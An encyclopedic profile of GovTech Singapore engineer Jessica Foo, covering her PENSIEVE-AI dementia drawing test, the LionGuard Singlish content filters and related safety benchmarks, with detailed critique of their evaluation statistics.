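# Jessica Foo: responsible-AI engineer at GovTech Singapore

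## Career, role and stated views on responsible AI

Jessica Foo is an AI engineer at the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech), where she works on the safety and fairness of the AI systems the government builds and uses. She and her colleague Shaun Khoo created LionGuard, a filter for harmful text in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They also wrote most of the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework, a method for managing the risks of AI systems that act on their own. Earlier, she helped build PENSIEVE-AI, a drawing test that screens older people for signs of dementia.

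Foo's work is of interest partly because she does it inside a government, while much of the published research on AI safety comes from universities or the companies that make the models. Other public agencies can use her small team's tests and filters on their own chatbots. The team publishes much of its work, so outsiders can examine how one state checks its own AI.

Nearly all of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that interpret and produce language after training on large amounts of text. Developers who build a chatbot on an LLM usually add checks called guardrails, which can score a user's question before it reaches the LLM or a reply before it reaches the user. The application then flags or blocks any text that scores above a limit the developers have set. GovTech has put demonstrations of several guardrails online, including one that detects when a conversation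 has strayed from the chatbot's purpose and one that detects when a reply reveals the developers' hidden instructions. Foo and Khoo (2024) argued in *LionGuard* that such checks matter most for LLMs with little safety training, because anyone can easily instruct those models to produce hateful material in bulk.

Agentic AI takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with little human input. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) lists the usual parts: an LLM as the reasoning core, a memory, a set of instructions, and tools for acting, such as querying a database or sending an email. An agent that goes wrong may therefore have already acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

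### GovTech and the Responsible AI team

GovTech builds digital systems for Singapore's public sector. In its recruitment notice *Data Scientist, AI Innovation*, the agency describes itself as the lead body for Smart Nation, the country's digitisation programme, and as the government's centre of expertise in fields including data science, AI and cybersecurity. Its AI Practice department builds AI capability for government. The programme for one of GovTech's public meetups lists Feng Yuzhang as the department's head.

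The Responsible AI team is part of the AI Practice. A GovTech job advertisement described its task as "defining, measuring, and mitigating" problems of responsible AI. The work follows that order. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers has to decide what counts as harmful, find out how often it happens, and only then choose a safeguard. Goh Jia Yi, an engineer on the team, taught the same sequence to outside developers at an August 2025 meetup, described in GovTech's *Building AI Responsibly Through Guardrails and Interpretability* (2025).

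National AI policy comes from outside GovTech. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission wrote Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which covers companies as well as the state. GovTech turns the framework's guidelines into engineering processes, playbooks and tools that agencies can apply. Staff roles are less strictly separated, since Khoo also held a post in the digital ministry's National AI Group, where he developed rules for the public sector's use of generative AI.

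### Career

The fullest account of Foo's education is a speaker biography on Lorong AI's event page *The One About Agents and Guardrails*, for a talk she and Khoo gave on the ARC Framework. It lists a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Pennsylvania, a master's in statistics from the University of Chicago and a master's in engineering from the National University of Singapore. No public biography gives dates for these degrees or for her arrival at GovTech.

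Foo's first documented project at GovTech is the dementia test, which GovTech and Singapore General Hospital began in 2020 as Project Pensieve. OpenGov Asia, a trade publication, named Foo and Howard Yang as its AI engineers. According to the Lorong AI biography, she developed computer-vision web platforms and a mobile application for GovTech before her present work. The biography does not name Pensieve, but this description fits a tablet app that analyses drawings. Liew, Foo and colleagues (2025) reported the scientific results for the finished test in *PENSIEVE-AI a brief cognitive test to detect cognitive impairment across diverse literacy*, published in *Nature Communications*. Foo is the second author, under her full name, Jessica Yi Hui Foo.

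By July 2024 she had moved into responsible AI. The LionGuard paper, from that month, credits her and Khoo with equal contributions. According to her Lorong AI biography, she also worked on fairness assessments of a generative-AI tool that the government uses internally.

Several papers followed in 2025. A publication list kept by Khoo shows Foo as first author of *Know Or Not*, a software library that tests how a chatbot behaves when its documents do not contain the answer. She is the last of six authors on two others, one on training LLMs to be safe in Singlish and one on evaluating the safety of finished LLM applications. GovTech had already presented the ARC Framework in its November 2025 article when *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) came out in December, setting out the framework as a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Khoo and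 Foo again share equal credit. The third author, Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is the team's most regular academic partner.

### Who leads the team

Public accounts of who runs the Responsible AI team differ. In its article of 21 November 2025, GovTech quotes "Jessica, who leads Responsible AI at GovTech". The article omits her surname, but she appears to be Jessica Foo, because the other two interviewees, Lois and Ding Yao, share their names with the guests who appeared with Foo on the agency's podcast that month, and the article refers readers to the podcast. On a personal page updated on 19 April, Khoo (2026) calls himself the technical lead of the same team and says that since January 2026 he has also been Assistant Head of the whole AI Practice, in charge of strategy, engagement and partnerships.

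Foo and Khoo seem to have shared the job, at least for a time. Lorong AI introduced them as "the technical leads" of the team, and Khoo's separate work-history page gives his title as Technical Co-Lead. If so, the GovTech article is correct but incomplete. It is unclear whether they still shared the job after Khoo's promotion, because his April 2026 page no longer includes "co-" in his title and does not mention Foo. No public page gives her a newer title than the one in the November 2025 article, so her exact position in late 2026 is unknown.

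Khoo came to the work more through policy than engineering. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and quantitative social science at Columbia, worked as a data scientist in Washington, and led a data science team at Singapore's Ministry of Manpower. He also teaches a course on data science and public policy at the National University of Singapore. On the work-history page he reports overseeing three data scientists, so the team is small for the number of tools that carry its name. Most of its papers are written by several colleagues.

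### What the team makes

Its most accessible product is the Responsible AI Playbook, a guide for public officers on how to test an AI system, add guardrails to it, and assess it for bias and misinformation. Agencies can also use two software tools. Litmus runs safety tests on an application before launch. Sentinel provides many guardrails through one connection, so developers do not have to find, install and maintain each filter themselves.

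Litmus and Sentinel belong to AI Guardian, a GovTech product division formed in July 2024. Singapore Technology Week's speaker profile of Benjamin Goh, AI Guardian's founding product manager, calls them "AI Testing as a Service" and "Guardrails as a Service". According to Khoo, the Responsible AI team developed the method for testing and guardrails, and the two products put it into practice for the entire public sector, which describes who may use them. The profile describes their actual use only as "gaining traction across government agencies", with no count of agencies or applications. Neither account separates Foo's contribution to the two products from her colleagues'.

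The team also ran a child-safety test of an education ministry chatbot. General-purpose safety tests suit such a system poorly, since a reply that is acceptable for an adult may be wrong for a twelve-year-old. The published benchmark, MinorBench, is a hand-built set of 299 prompts that measures the risk that an LLM gives children unsuitable content. Khoo, Gabriel Chua and Rachel Shong wrote it without Foo, so it is evidence of the team's range, not of her own research.

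### Her views, and the agency's

Foo has given her opinions most fully in the 10 November 2025 episode of *GovTech Decoded*, the agency's podcast, which was about agentic AI. GovTech lists her as a guest with Lois Jl, a data scientist, and Wan Ding Yao, a cybersecurity engineer. Foo spoke about safeguards. Lois works on agents that help officers find emerging topics in large sets of policy data, and Wan works on agents that take over routine threat-hunting.

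She organises responsible AI around six principles, which belong to the agency as much as to her. GovTech's article gives them as follows:

- safety, meaning that an AI system should not cause harm
- fairness, or guarding against bias and discrimination
- robustness, or performing reliably and as intended
- security and privacy, chiefly the protection of citizens' data
- explainability, so that the people a decision affects can understand it
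- transparency, so that others can trace how a system works

Foo's comment on the list is more careful than the list itself. If AI systems follow the principles, she told the agency, "then we are guaranteed, or rather, we are more assured" of using AI responsibly. Her correction is consistent with the ARC paper, in which Khoo, Foo and colleagues warn that significant risk is likely to remain in an agentic system even after its developers have added several controls.

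The team can measure some of the six principles much better than others. Khoo describes its research as covering safety, robustness, fairness and evaluations, and the public benchmark GovTech uses to compare LLMs scores them on safety, robustness and fairness. In its list of tools by principle, GovTech matches the Playbook to safety and fairness, AI Guardian to robustness and security, and the newer version of LionGuard to fairness and safety. No tool in that list is matched to explainability or transparency. For those two principles, the public evidence is GovTech's stated intent that every system be "designed to be explainable" to citizens.

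Human oversight is GovTech policy, so Foo should not get personal credit or blame for it. The agency says that it retains human oversight of all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens, and that AI supports an officer's judgement without replacing it. It also keeps internal tools, such as the Pair writing and research assistant, apart from sensitive citizen data. Foo's published work is in slight tension with the commitment to human oversight. In the ARC paper, she and her co-authors list as a weakness of several security frameworks for agents that their controls "rely heavily on human oversight". The two positions are compatible, since a person can sign off a decision on someone's benefits while automatic controls monitor the hundreds of small steps an agent takes. But the policy was easier to keep when AI only drafted text, because a final human sign-off covers less of the process as agents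 take more steps alone.

Foo also gave her own views on the podcast, though it is her employer's programme. She called policy officers, the civil servants who design public schemes and rules, the first line of defence, which puts part of the responsibility for safe AI on people who do not write code. The ARC paper similarly argues that laypeople find risks intuitive when they are described as actions a system can take, such as making a payment, and that a method only specialists can follow will struggle to win adoption. However, officers can only stop failures they recognise, and LLM errors are often fluent and plausible. Much therefore depends on whether busy officials read and apply the Playbook, and GovTech has published no evidence on whether they do.

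Foo also wants shared definitions across government. Without them, two agencies can both report that a chatbot is "safe" and mean different things. When Foo and Khoo compared the leading commercial filters in 2024, for example, OpenAI's had a category for self-harm but none for general rudeness or profanity, while the filter from Jigsaw, a Google unit, covered rudeness and profanity but had no category for self-harm. Shared definitions also save work. Khoo and colleagues consider a separate in-depth assessment of every agentic system "unsustainable in the long run", and an agency can reuse another's assessment only if both have measured the same thing. However, shared definitions can fit particular uses less well. For the education ministry's chatbot, a definition of harmful content broad enough for every ministry would have been too loose for children.

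She publishes because it invites criticism. This matters more for GovTech than for a university laboratory, because the agency builds both AI tools for government and the tests those tools must pass. The criticism drawn so far is hard to gauge. LionGuard was reviewed for the industry track of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, and the paper on evaluating applications was reviewed for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Khoo lists *Know Or Not* and the paper on safety training in Singlish as preprints under review. Releasing data lets outsiders go further than reviewers and rerun the tests, but few seem to be doing so, judging by the 32 recent downloads shown on GovTech's MinorBench page.

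Foo argues that the state should be involved because government can build tests that companies may have no motive to build. Her best example is Singlish. Singapore has fewer than six million residents, and Foo and Khoo found in 2024 that the most widely used commercial filters had not been rigorously tested on languages with so little training data. They also acknowledged that companies were gradually adding languages, so companies may close some of these gaps without public money. They are less likely to build a test for one ministry's classroom chatbot, because the ministry would be the only customer.

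## The drawing test for dementia

Before she moved to responsible AI, Foo worked on PENSIEVE-AI, a test in which an older person makes four drawings on a tablet. The test uses the drawings to estimate how likely the person is to have dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI). MCI is a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing but has little effect on daily life. It often comes before dementia, and the hospital behind the test calls it "pre-dementia".

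Many people with either condition do not know they have it. Liew and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 90% of people with cognitive impairment never receive a formal diagnosis, often because the early symptoms look like ordinary forgetfulness. They then miss out on medication, and their families on support. Most short tests need a trained professional, and a common one, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), takes 15 to 20 minutes per person. OpenGov Asia noted that in Singapore, the staff who can give such tests work mostly in hospital memory clinics, which many older people rarely visit.

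Literacy is another obstacle. Researchers developed most of the short tests in well-educated populations, and the tests are designed for people who can read and write. Singaporeans now over 65 grew up when the country was much poorer, and some never went to school.

Liew Tau Ming, a geriatric psychiatrist at Singapore General Hospital, wanted a test that people could take by themselves and without reading. Liew (2025) writes in *The Journey Behind PENSIEVE-AI* that the collaboration began when he met Christopher Sia, then an assistant director at GovTech, by chance in 2019. The hospital's specialists designed the drawing tasks and diagnosed the volunteers, while GovTech built the app and the AI model. The digital government office under the Prime Minister funded the project.

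### How the test works

Guided by a recorded voice in English or Mandarin, the person copies a complex figure and a simple one, draws a clock, and then redraws the complex figure from memory. The copying tasks test visual and spatial skills, the clock tests attention and planning, and the last drawing tests memory. Many of the volunteers had little experience of touch screens, so the designer, Rachel Shong, chose a stylus that looks like an ordinary hexagonal pencil and has no buttons.

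The tablet also records how the person draws, including long pauses between strokes, repeated attempts and replays of the instructions. Two people can produce the same clock, one quickly and the other after several false starts. On paper, that difference would be lost unless an examiner had watched and taken notes.

In the 2025 study, half of the participants finished within 3.7 minutes, and 69% needed no supervision. The test was harder for people with dementia, who need it most. Only 7 of the 44 completed it unsupervised, and their median time was 6.7 minutes. Liew and colleagues suggest placing the test at kiosks in clinics, with volunteers on standby. Judging by these figures, the volunteers would be essential.

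### What Foo and Howard Yang built

The paper credits Foo and Howard Yang with developing the deep-learning models. Foo also wrote the first draft with Liew, who did the statistical analysis. The hospital group and GovTech have filed a provisional patent on the test, naming Liew and Foo as co-inventors.

The engineers' first problem was a shortage of data, because every training example required an older volunteer and a specialist's diagnosis. According to OpenGov Asia, the team first tried the idea on a small synthetic dataset, and Foo and Yang used meta-learning to make better use of their limited data. In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

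They also treated each drawing as a sequence of strokes, using two kinds of recurrent network. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has "gates" that control what it keeps, adds and forgets, so it can connect a hesitation early in a drawing with a mistake much later. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) does the same job with fewer gates. An early version, which collected drawings from 1,000 older people, was over 80% accurate.

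The published model uses neither kind of network. Liew and colleagues tested a GRU combined with an image network, but it did worse than VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network that analyzes the finished picture. They do not mention LSTMs or meta-learning in the article.

The team ranked the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with impairment a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect model 100%. The GRU model scored 82.8% and VGG-16 scored 88.2%. When the team added the record of pauses, replays and repeated attempts, VGG-16 rose to 93.2%, while the GRU model reached only 84.9%. Foo and Yang were right that the way a person draws carries useful information, although VGG-16 outperformed their original method of reading it.

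The final model also uses years of education, which left the AUC almost unchanged at 93.1% but raised the PR-AUC from 70.8% to 74.1%. PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged people who are impaired) against recall (the share of impaired people the model flags). It is a harder test when the condition is rare, because even a few false alarms among many healthy people lower precision substantially.

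About 86% of the participants were healthy, so a model could seem accurate by calling nearly everyone healthy. To counter this, the engineers used focal loss, which gives less weight during training to cases the model already classifies confidently and correctly. This gives harder cases, many of them impaired people, more influence on what the model learns.

### The 2025 study

Between March 2022 and August 2024 the team recruited 1,758 people aged 65 or over who lived in the community. All had diabetes, high blood pressure or high blood lipids, which raise the risk of cognitive impairment. After the drawing test, each person had interviews and detailed cognitive tests, and three dementia specialists agreed on a diagnosis without seeing the drawings. They found mild cognitive impairment in 195 people and dementia in 44.

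The team then randomly divided the participants, training the models on 700 people, tuning them on 400 and testing them on the remaining 658, of whom 84 had MCI or dementia. However, it also used the test group to choose the best model and to set the cutoffs between risk bands. The model that scores best on one group usually does so partly by luck, so the published results are probably a little better than the test would achieve on new people.

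The 93% reported in the press is the AUC, but Singapore General Hospital's *SGH AI drawing app shows high accuracy in detecting pre-dementia* (2025) calls it "an accuracy of 93 percent", and newspapers repeated the phrase. Accuracy is the share of people a test classifies correctly, which depends on the cutoff. From the paper's counts, accuracy is 81% at the lower of the test's two cutoffs and 92% at the upper one. A test that called everyone healthy would have been right 87% of the time, so even the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The press release also applies the 93% to pre-dementia alone, but the study measured MCI and dementia together. Dementia is easier to detect, so the AUC for MCI alone is probably lower.

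The two cutoffs sort people into three bands. The 658 people in the test group fell into them as follows:

| Result | Model's score | Healthy | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely to have impairment | below 13% | 461 | 12 | 0 |
| Higher risk | 13–44% | 106 | 28 | 4 |
| Likely to have impairment | 45% or more | 7 | 28 | 12 |

Of the people in the lowest band, 97.5% were healthy and none had dementia. Only 16 of all the people tested had dementia, however, so the test could still miss some cases in wider use. In the top band, 85% had MCI or dementia. A result in the middle band is much less certain. About a fifth of everyone tested fell in this band, and fewer than a quarter of them were impaired. Liew and colleagues suggest that people with this result repeat the test in a year, or see a doctor if they are worried.

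The meaning of a positive result also depends on how common impairment is among the people tested. Suppose 1,000 older people take the test and 200 of them are impaired, which is close to the hospital's figures for Singapore, where about one older person in eight has MCI and one in eleven has dementia. In the study, 48% of impaired people and 1.2% of healthy people landed in the top band. At those rates, about 95 of the 200 impaired people and 10 of the 800 healthy people would land there, so someone in the top band would have roughly a 90% chance of being impaired. But more than half of the impaired people would not be in that band. About 76 would land in the middle band, and the other 29 would be told that impairment was less likely.

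If only 50 of the 1,000 were impaired, the top band would contain about 24 impaired people and 12 healthy ones, so a third of the positive results would be false alarms.

### Does it work for people with little schooling?

The main argument for a drawing test is that it depends less on literacy. The test performed well across education groups, but less consistently than Liew and colleagues describe in their summary. Its AUC was 98.2% for people with more than ten years of schooling and 90.0% for those with ten years or fewer, and the margins of error do not overlap. In the less-schooled group, the MoCA's AUC was 95.0%.

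The comparison with the MoCA is unfair to PENSIEVE-AI, though, because the specialists saw each person's MoCA score when they made the diagnosis. This makes the score appear to predict the diagnosis better than it does. The same problem affects the hour-long battery of tests that the press release calls the "gold standard". The drawing test did clearly better than a questionnaire for relatives, whose results the specialists had not seen. The questionnaire scored 73.2% in the less-schooled group.

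Ten years of schooling is also a high cutoff for a claim about literacy. About three-quarters of the participants had at least nine years, and most people with that much schooling can read. The study therefore gives good evidence about people who left school early, but much weaker evidence about people who never learned to read, who have the most to gain from a test without text.

Most of the test's power comes from redrawing the complex figure from memory, which achieved an AUC of 89.8% by itself. The clock, the most common drawing task in other digital tests, achieved 76.2%. Leaving out the simple figure lowered the full test's score by only one point.

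### Limits of the evidence

All the participants lived in Singapore, and 94% were ethnic Chinese. The test group contained only 37 Malay or Indian people, too few to show reliably whether the model works as well for them. Liew and colleagues hope to use the test elsewhere in Asia and in poorer countries, but they acknowledge that culture can affect how people draw and that the test needs new trials there. The test is ill-suited to people with poor sight or unsteady hands, and it may miss forms of dementia that first affect language.

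Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the participants did not agree to public sharing of their data. Only qualified academics can request a minimal dataset, and only to replicate the study. This restriction is reasonable for medical records, but it makes the dementia test harder to examine than the datasets Foo's team later released.

A correct result also does little good if the person doesn't act on it. In *Determinants of Medical Help–Seeking Behavior Following Case Finding of Early Cognitive Impairment*, Lim, Xin and colleagues (2026) report that the team referred 48 people from the study directly to the hospital's memory clinics, and 10 missed their appointments despite text reminders and calls from a case manager. Some of the 26 patients and carers they interviewed thought forgetfulness was a normal part of old age. Others worried about the cost of brain scans or doubted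 the result. One carer never read the result letter because she assumed it was confidential and meant for the doctor.

These people had a diagnosis from three specialists. Someone who has only a score from a tablet may be even less inclined to see a doctor, so the dropout rate in ordinary use could be higher.

Experts also disagree about whether health services should screen every older person. Liew (2026) notes in *From 'Deep Fakes' to Digital Twins* that the US Preventive Services Task Force has found too little evidence to recommend it. Liew's later research favours testing only people aged 75 or over who are already worried about their memory, which gave the best balance of cost and reach in a computer simulation of Singapore's 753,905 older residents. This group would probably contain a higher proportion of impaired people, which would reduce the share of false alarms. Liew says researchers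 have yet to evaluate the long-term benefits and harms for the people such a programme identifies.

### Status in 2026

In July 2025 the hospital was still discussing how to offer the test to all older Singaporeans. The Straits Times' *AI-powered app accurately identifies pre-dementia seniors, to be available in 2026* (2025) reported that tablets might go to community sites, but that people would not be able to download the app to their phones, in case they memorised the drawings. In November 2025 Foo said on GovTech's podcast that the tool was still a trial version. In May 2026 Lim and colleagues described their interviews as part of a larger effort to deploy it. No public source confirms that the planned 2026 launch has happened.

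The 2025 article is Foo's only known publication on the test. She is not listed as an author on the interview study or on *An Ultra-Brief Informant Questionnaire for Case Finding of Cognitive Impairment*, a related paper by the study's clinicians, Liew, Yip and colleagues.

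## LionGuard and the moderation of Singlish

Foo's first known project in responsible AI was LionGuard, the Singlish filter she built with Khoo. They argued that the filters most developers use reflect a Western view of harmful speech, and so miss insults that most Singaporeans would recognise. Singlish borrows words from several languages and fits them to English grammar. "Chionging", for instance, combines a Chinese verb meaning "to rush" with the English "-ing". Online forum users keep adding slang, abbreviations and slurs that rarely appear elsewhere.

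Foo and Khoo tested a forum comment mocking secondary schools for worshipping "AMDK", a sarcastic term for white people as a superior group. LionGuard flagged it as toxic, while Perspective, the filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, let it through. But LionGuard missed a comment celebrating "one scum less in this world", which Perspective caught. General filters seemed to do better when the offensive words were ordinary English, though Foo and Khoo based this on only a few examples.

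### How Foo and Khoo built the filter

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on three Singapore sections of Reddit and a HardwareZone forum known for misogyny and xenophobia. Few were harmful, partly because the forums' moderators had already deleted the worst. Foo and Khoo therefore selected 138,000 comments, half from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words and half from everything else.

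They defined seven kinds of harm: hateful, harassing, sexual, violent and toxic text, and text that encourages self-harm or public harm such as crime. The list combines categories from existing filters and two Singapore rulebooks, the Code of Internet Practice and the Code of Practice for Online Safety. "Toxic" is the broadest category and includes anything rude, disrespectful or profane.

LLMs then labelled the comments. Each model received a glossary of Singlish slang, some worked examples, and instructions to consider the seven harms in turn and give a reason for each answer. To check the labels, the team labelled 200 difficult comments itself and used them to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Llama 2 labelled almost every comment unsafe. It flagged one about a traveller who carries po chai pills, a stomach remedy, because the pills might be sexual enhancers. Foo and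 Khoo dropped Llama 2 and kept the other three.

Foo and Khoo also had to decide how many of the three LLMs must agree before a label counted. They compared the options by F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Requiring all three to agree gave an F1 of 0.983, while a majority vote gave 0.916. They chose unanimity because they cared more about accurate labels than about having more of them. However, the three LLMs agreed on only 61% of the 200 comments, and the 0.983 covers only those, so part of the advantage comes from leaving out the harder cases. In the full dataset, unanimity left 99,597 comments for the main model, which sorts text into safe and unsafe. Foo and Khoo also trained a separate model for each of the seven harms.

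LionGuard first uses an embedding model to turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A ridge classifier then multiplies each number by a weight learned from the labelled comments and adds up the results to get a score. "Ridge" refers to a penalty on large weights, which makes the classifier less likely to learn quirks of its training data. The ridge classifier did at least as well as two more complex classifiers.

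### Results against the filters of 2023 and 2024

Because harmful comments were rare, Foo and Khoo used PR-AUC, the measure of precision against recall also used in the dementia study. A filter that guessed at random would score roughly the share of harmful texts, which is about 0.08 for the binary model and far lower for most single harms. The table gives results for unsafe text in general and for three of the seven harms. A dash means the filter had no matching category.

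| Filter | Any unsafe text | Hateful | Sexual | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.819 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.675 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.488 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 0.588 | 0.212 | – | – |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 0.459 | 0.190 | 0.230 | 0.370 |

These figures compare LionGuard with tools from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't describe current products. LlamaGuard was in its first version, and OpenAI has since replaced its moderation model.

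The choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice of classifier. LionGuard uses BGE Large, a general-purpose model. When Foo and Khoo replaced it with SingBERT, a model already trained on Singlish, the score fell from 0.819 to 0.194. HateBERT, a model trained on abusive English, scored 0.083, about the same as random guessing. Foo and Khoo suggest that BGE Large did well because of its size and original training. Size can't be the main reason, since BERT Large is slightly bigger and scored only 0.183. Extra training on 500,000 Singapore comments didn't help BGE Large. LionGuard seems to have learned about Singlish mostly from the labelled comments.

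Checking a text with LionGuard cost 97% less than using all three labelling LLMs, although PaLM 2 alone cost less than LionGuard. GovTech used LionGuard internally alongside filters for irrelevant topics and for prompt injection, in which a user tries to override a chatbot's instructions.

### How strong is the evidence?

The same three LLMs labelled both the training set and the test set. The results therefore measure how well LionGuard reproduces the LLMs' judgement, including any mistakes they share. The comparison also favours LionGuard because it was trained on the definitions of harm used in the test, while its rivals follow their own companies' definitions.

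Foo and Khoo compared the LLMs' labels with people's. They hired 95 Singapore residents through an annotation company, and three people labelled each of 11,997 comments. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 52.9% of cases. In 3,332 comments, or 28% of the sample, the three people agreed with one another and so did the three LLMs. The two groups gave the same answer on 94.1% of these comments, which were probably the easiest. Foo and Khoo acknowledge that they have not settled how good the LLMs' labels are on contentious comments.

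People and LLMs agreed 100% of the time on whether a comment involved self-harm, but nearly all of these matches must have been on comments that both judged unrelated to it. Only 0.06% of the full dataset has the self-harm label, so the sample probably contained about seven such comments.

The choice of labellers is another weakness. 89% were Chinese, compared with about three-quarters of Singapore's residents, although Foo and Khoo describe the group as reflecting the country's population. Only 5% were Malay and 3% Indian, even though LionGuard must detect several slurs aimed at those groups.

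A more realistic test used text written by an LLM, since that is what a chatbot's guardrail has to check. Foo and Khoo told Llama 3 to agree warmly with forum comments in the same Singlish style. They picked 100 replies that LionGuard considered unsafe and 100 that it considered safe, then labelled all 200 themselves. They judged only 50 unsafe, so at least half of LionGuard's 100 flags were false alarms. LionGuard's PR-AUC was 0.60 and OpenAI's was 0.62, so LionGuard's large lead on forum comments disappeared.

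The results for rare harms are harder to believe. Foo and Khoo list the precision and recall at each cutoff they recommend to users. For self-harm, precision is 0.009 and recall is 0.063. A filter would get those scores if it caught one of 16 self-harm texts and raised about 110 false alarms. If that cutoff gives the best balance available, the whole precision-recall curve must lie close to zero, and the PR-AUC can't be 0.507 on the same texts.

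Foo and Khoo do not discuss the mismatch. It may come from how they calculated the area, though this is only an inference. A common method joins the points on the curve with straight lines, and for a rare harm it gives about 0.5 even to a model that rates every text the same. They may also have used different texts for the two tables. In either case, the 0.507 is poor evidence that the first LionGuard could detect self-harm.

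The evidence is much better for toxic text, where the middle cutoff has a precision of 0.789 and a recall of 0.721. Toxic comments make up 87% of those labelled unsafe, so the headline score of 0.819 mainly reflects how well LionGuard detects rudeness and profanity.

### Training an LLM to be safer in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to make an LLM less likely to write harmful Singlish, whereas a filter leaves the LLM itself unchanged. Isaac Lim of GovTech led the work, and Foo is a co-author. The team used SEA-Lion v2.1, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for Southeast Asia, with prompts from the LionGuard dataset.

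The team compared three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy examples of good replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single replies marked as good or bad, which are easier to collect than pairs. Supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO worked best and needed fewer examples than DPO. Lim and colleagues proposed a variant, KTO-S, which makes training more stable by changing how it limits the model's drift from its original behaviour.

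Lim and colleagues report in their abstract that the training reduced Singlish toxicity by 99%. The improvement also carried over to ToxiGen, a public set of toxic statements about minority groups.

LionGuard classified replies as toxic or not, so its errors affect the result. The model kept its performance on standard LLM benchmarks, but those benchmarks might not show whether it had also started refusing harmless questions in coarse Singlish. GovTech has released a "secure" version of SEA-Lion v2.1 that appears to come from this study.

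Newer LLMs may need less of this training. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* tests current models in four Singapore settings on 50 harmful prompts drawn from Singlish forums and from deliberate attempts to fool filters. On average the models refuse 88% of them, which leaves about one in eight for a filter to catch.

### LionGuard 2

In 2025, GovTech replaced the first LionGuard with a version that handles English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. Foo did not co-write the paper on the new version, but *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on her work. It reuses forum comments from the first project and takes its six harm categories from a paper she co-wrote on testing LLM applications. Some of the categories now have two levels of severity, so the filter can distinguish a discriminatory remark from a call for violence against a group.

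LionGuard 2 again combines an embedding model with a small classifier, this time a neural network that trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. It learned from only 26,207 texts, mostly Singapore forum comments. Three newer LLMs labelled the texts, and the team again kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The team had chosen these LLMs by comparing six LLMs with six people who labelled the same examples.

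The project also produced the best evidence for Foo and Khoo's original claim. A filter trained only on Singapore comments had an average F1 of 80.3%, while one of the same design trained only on public English datasets had 45.3%. Training on both raised the average only slightly, to 81.5%. Machine translation did not work as a substitute for local text. When Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations to the training data, the F1 on one Tamil test fell from 66.5% to 23.1%.

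Tan and colleagues tested the filter on 17 test sets: one internal set, three Singapore collections in four languages each, and four general sets in English. Thian reported in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that they had compared it with 16 other systems, but the paper compares it with six competing systems and the first LionGuard. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on three of the sets. The first two are from RabakBench, a collection of Singapore texts.

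| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | OpenAI's English set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | – | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 70.6 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 82.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

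By 2025 most of the rival filters did better on Singlish than the first LionGuard, the opposite of the 2024 result. This may be partly because Tan and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for every filter. The best cutoff for toxic text in Foo and Khoo's paper was 0.136, so 0.5 may have been too high for their model.

LionGuard 2's lead on Singlish is also less impressive than it looks in the table. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how RabakBench was made, has the same four authors as the LionGuard 2 paper. The same three LLMs labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data. Of the benchmark's 1,341 Singlish texts, 293 came from attempts to fool five existing filters, including the first LionGuard and those of OpenAI, AWS and Azure. LionGuard 2 had an advantage because it was not one of the five.

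A bigger problem is that about 77% of RabakBench is unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87%, almost the same as LionGuard 2's. The benchmark shows that the other filters miss a lot of harmful Singlish, but it is a much weaker test of whether LionGuard 2 leaves harmless Singlish alone.

People wrote and labelled a smaller test of 391 cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 was right on 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay ones, ahead of all five rivals tested. It was right on only 40.7% of the Tamil cases, whereas flagging every case would have been right on two-thirds of them. Azure's filter was slightly more accurate overall than LionGuard 2, at 72.6% against 70.6%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in Tamil and recommend human oversight wherever mistakes would be serious.

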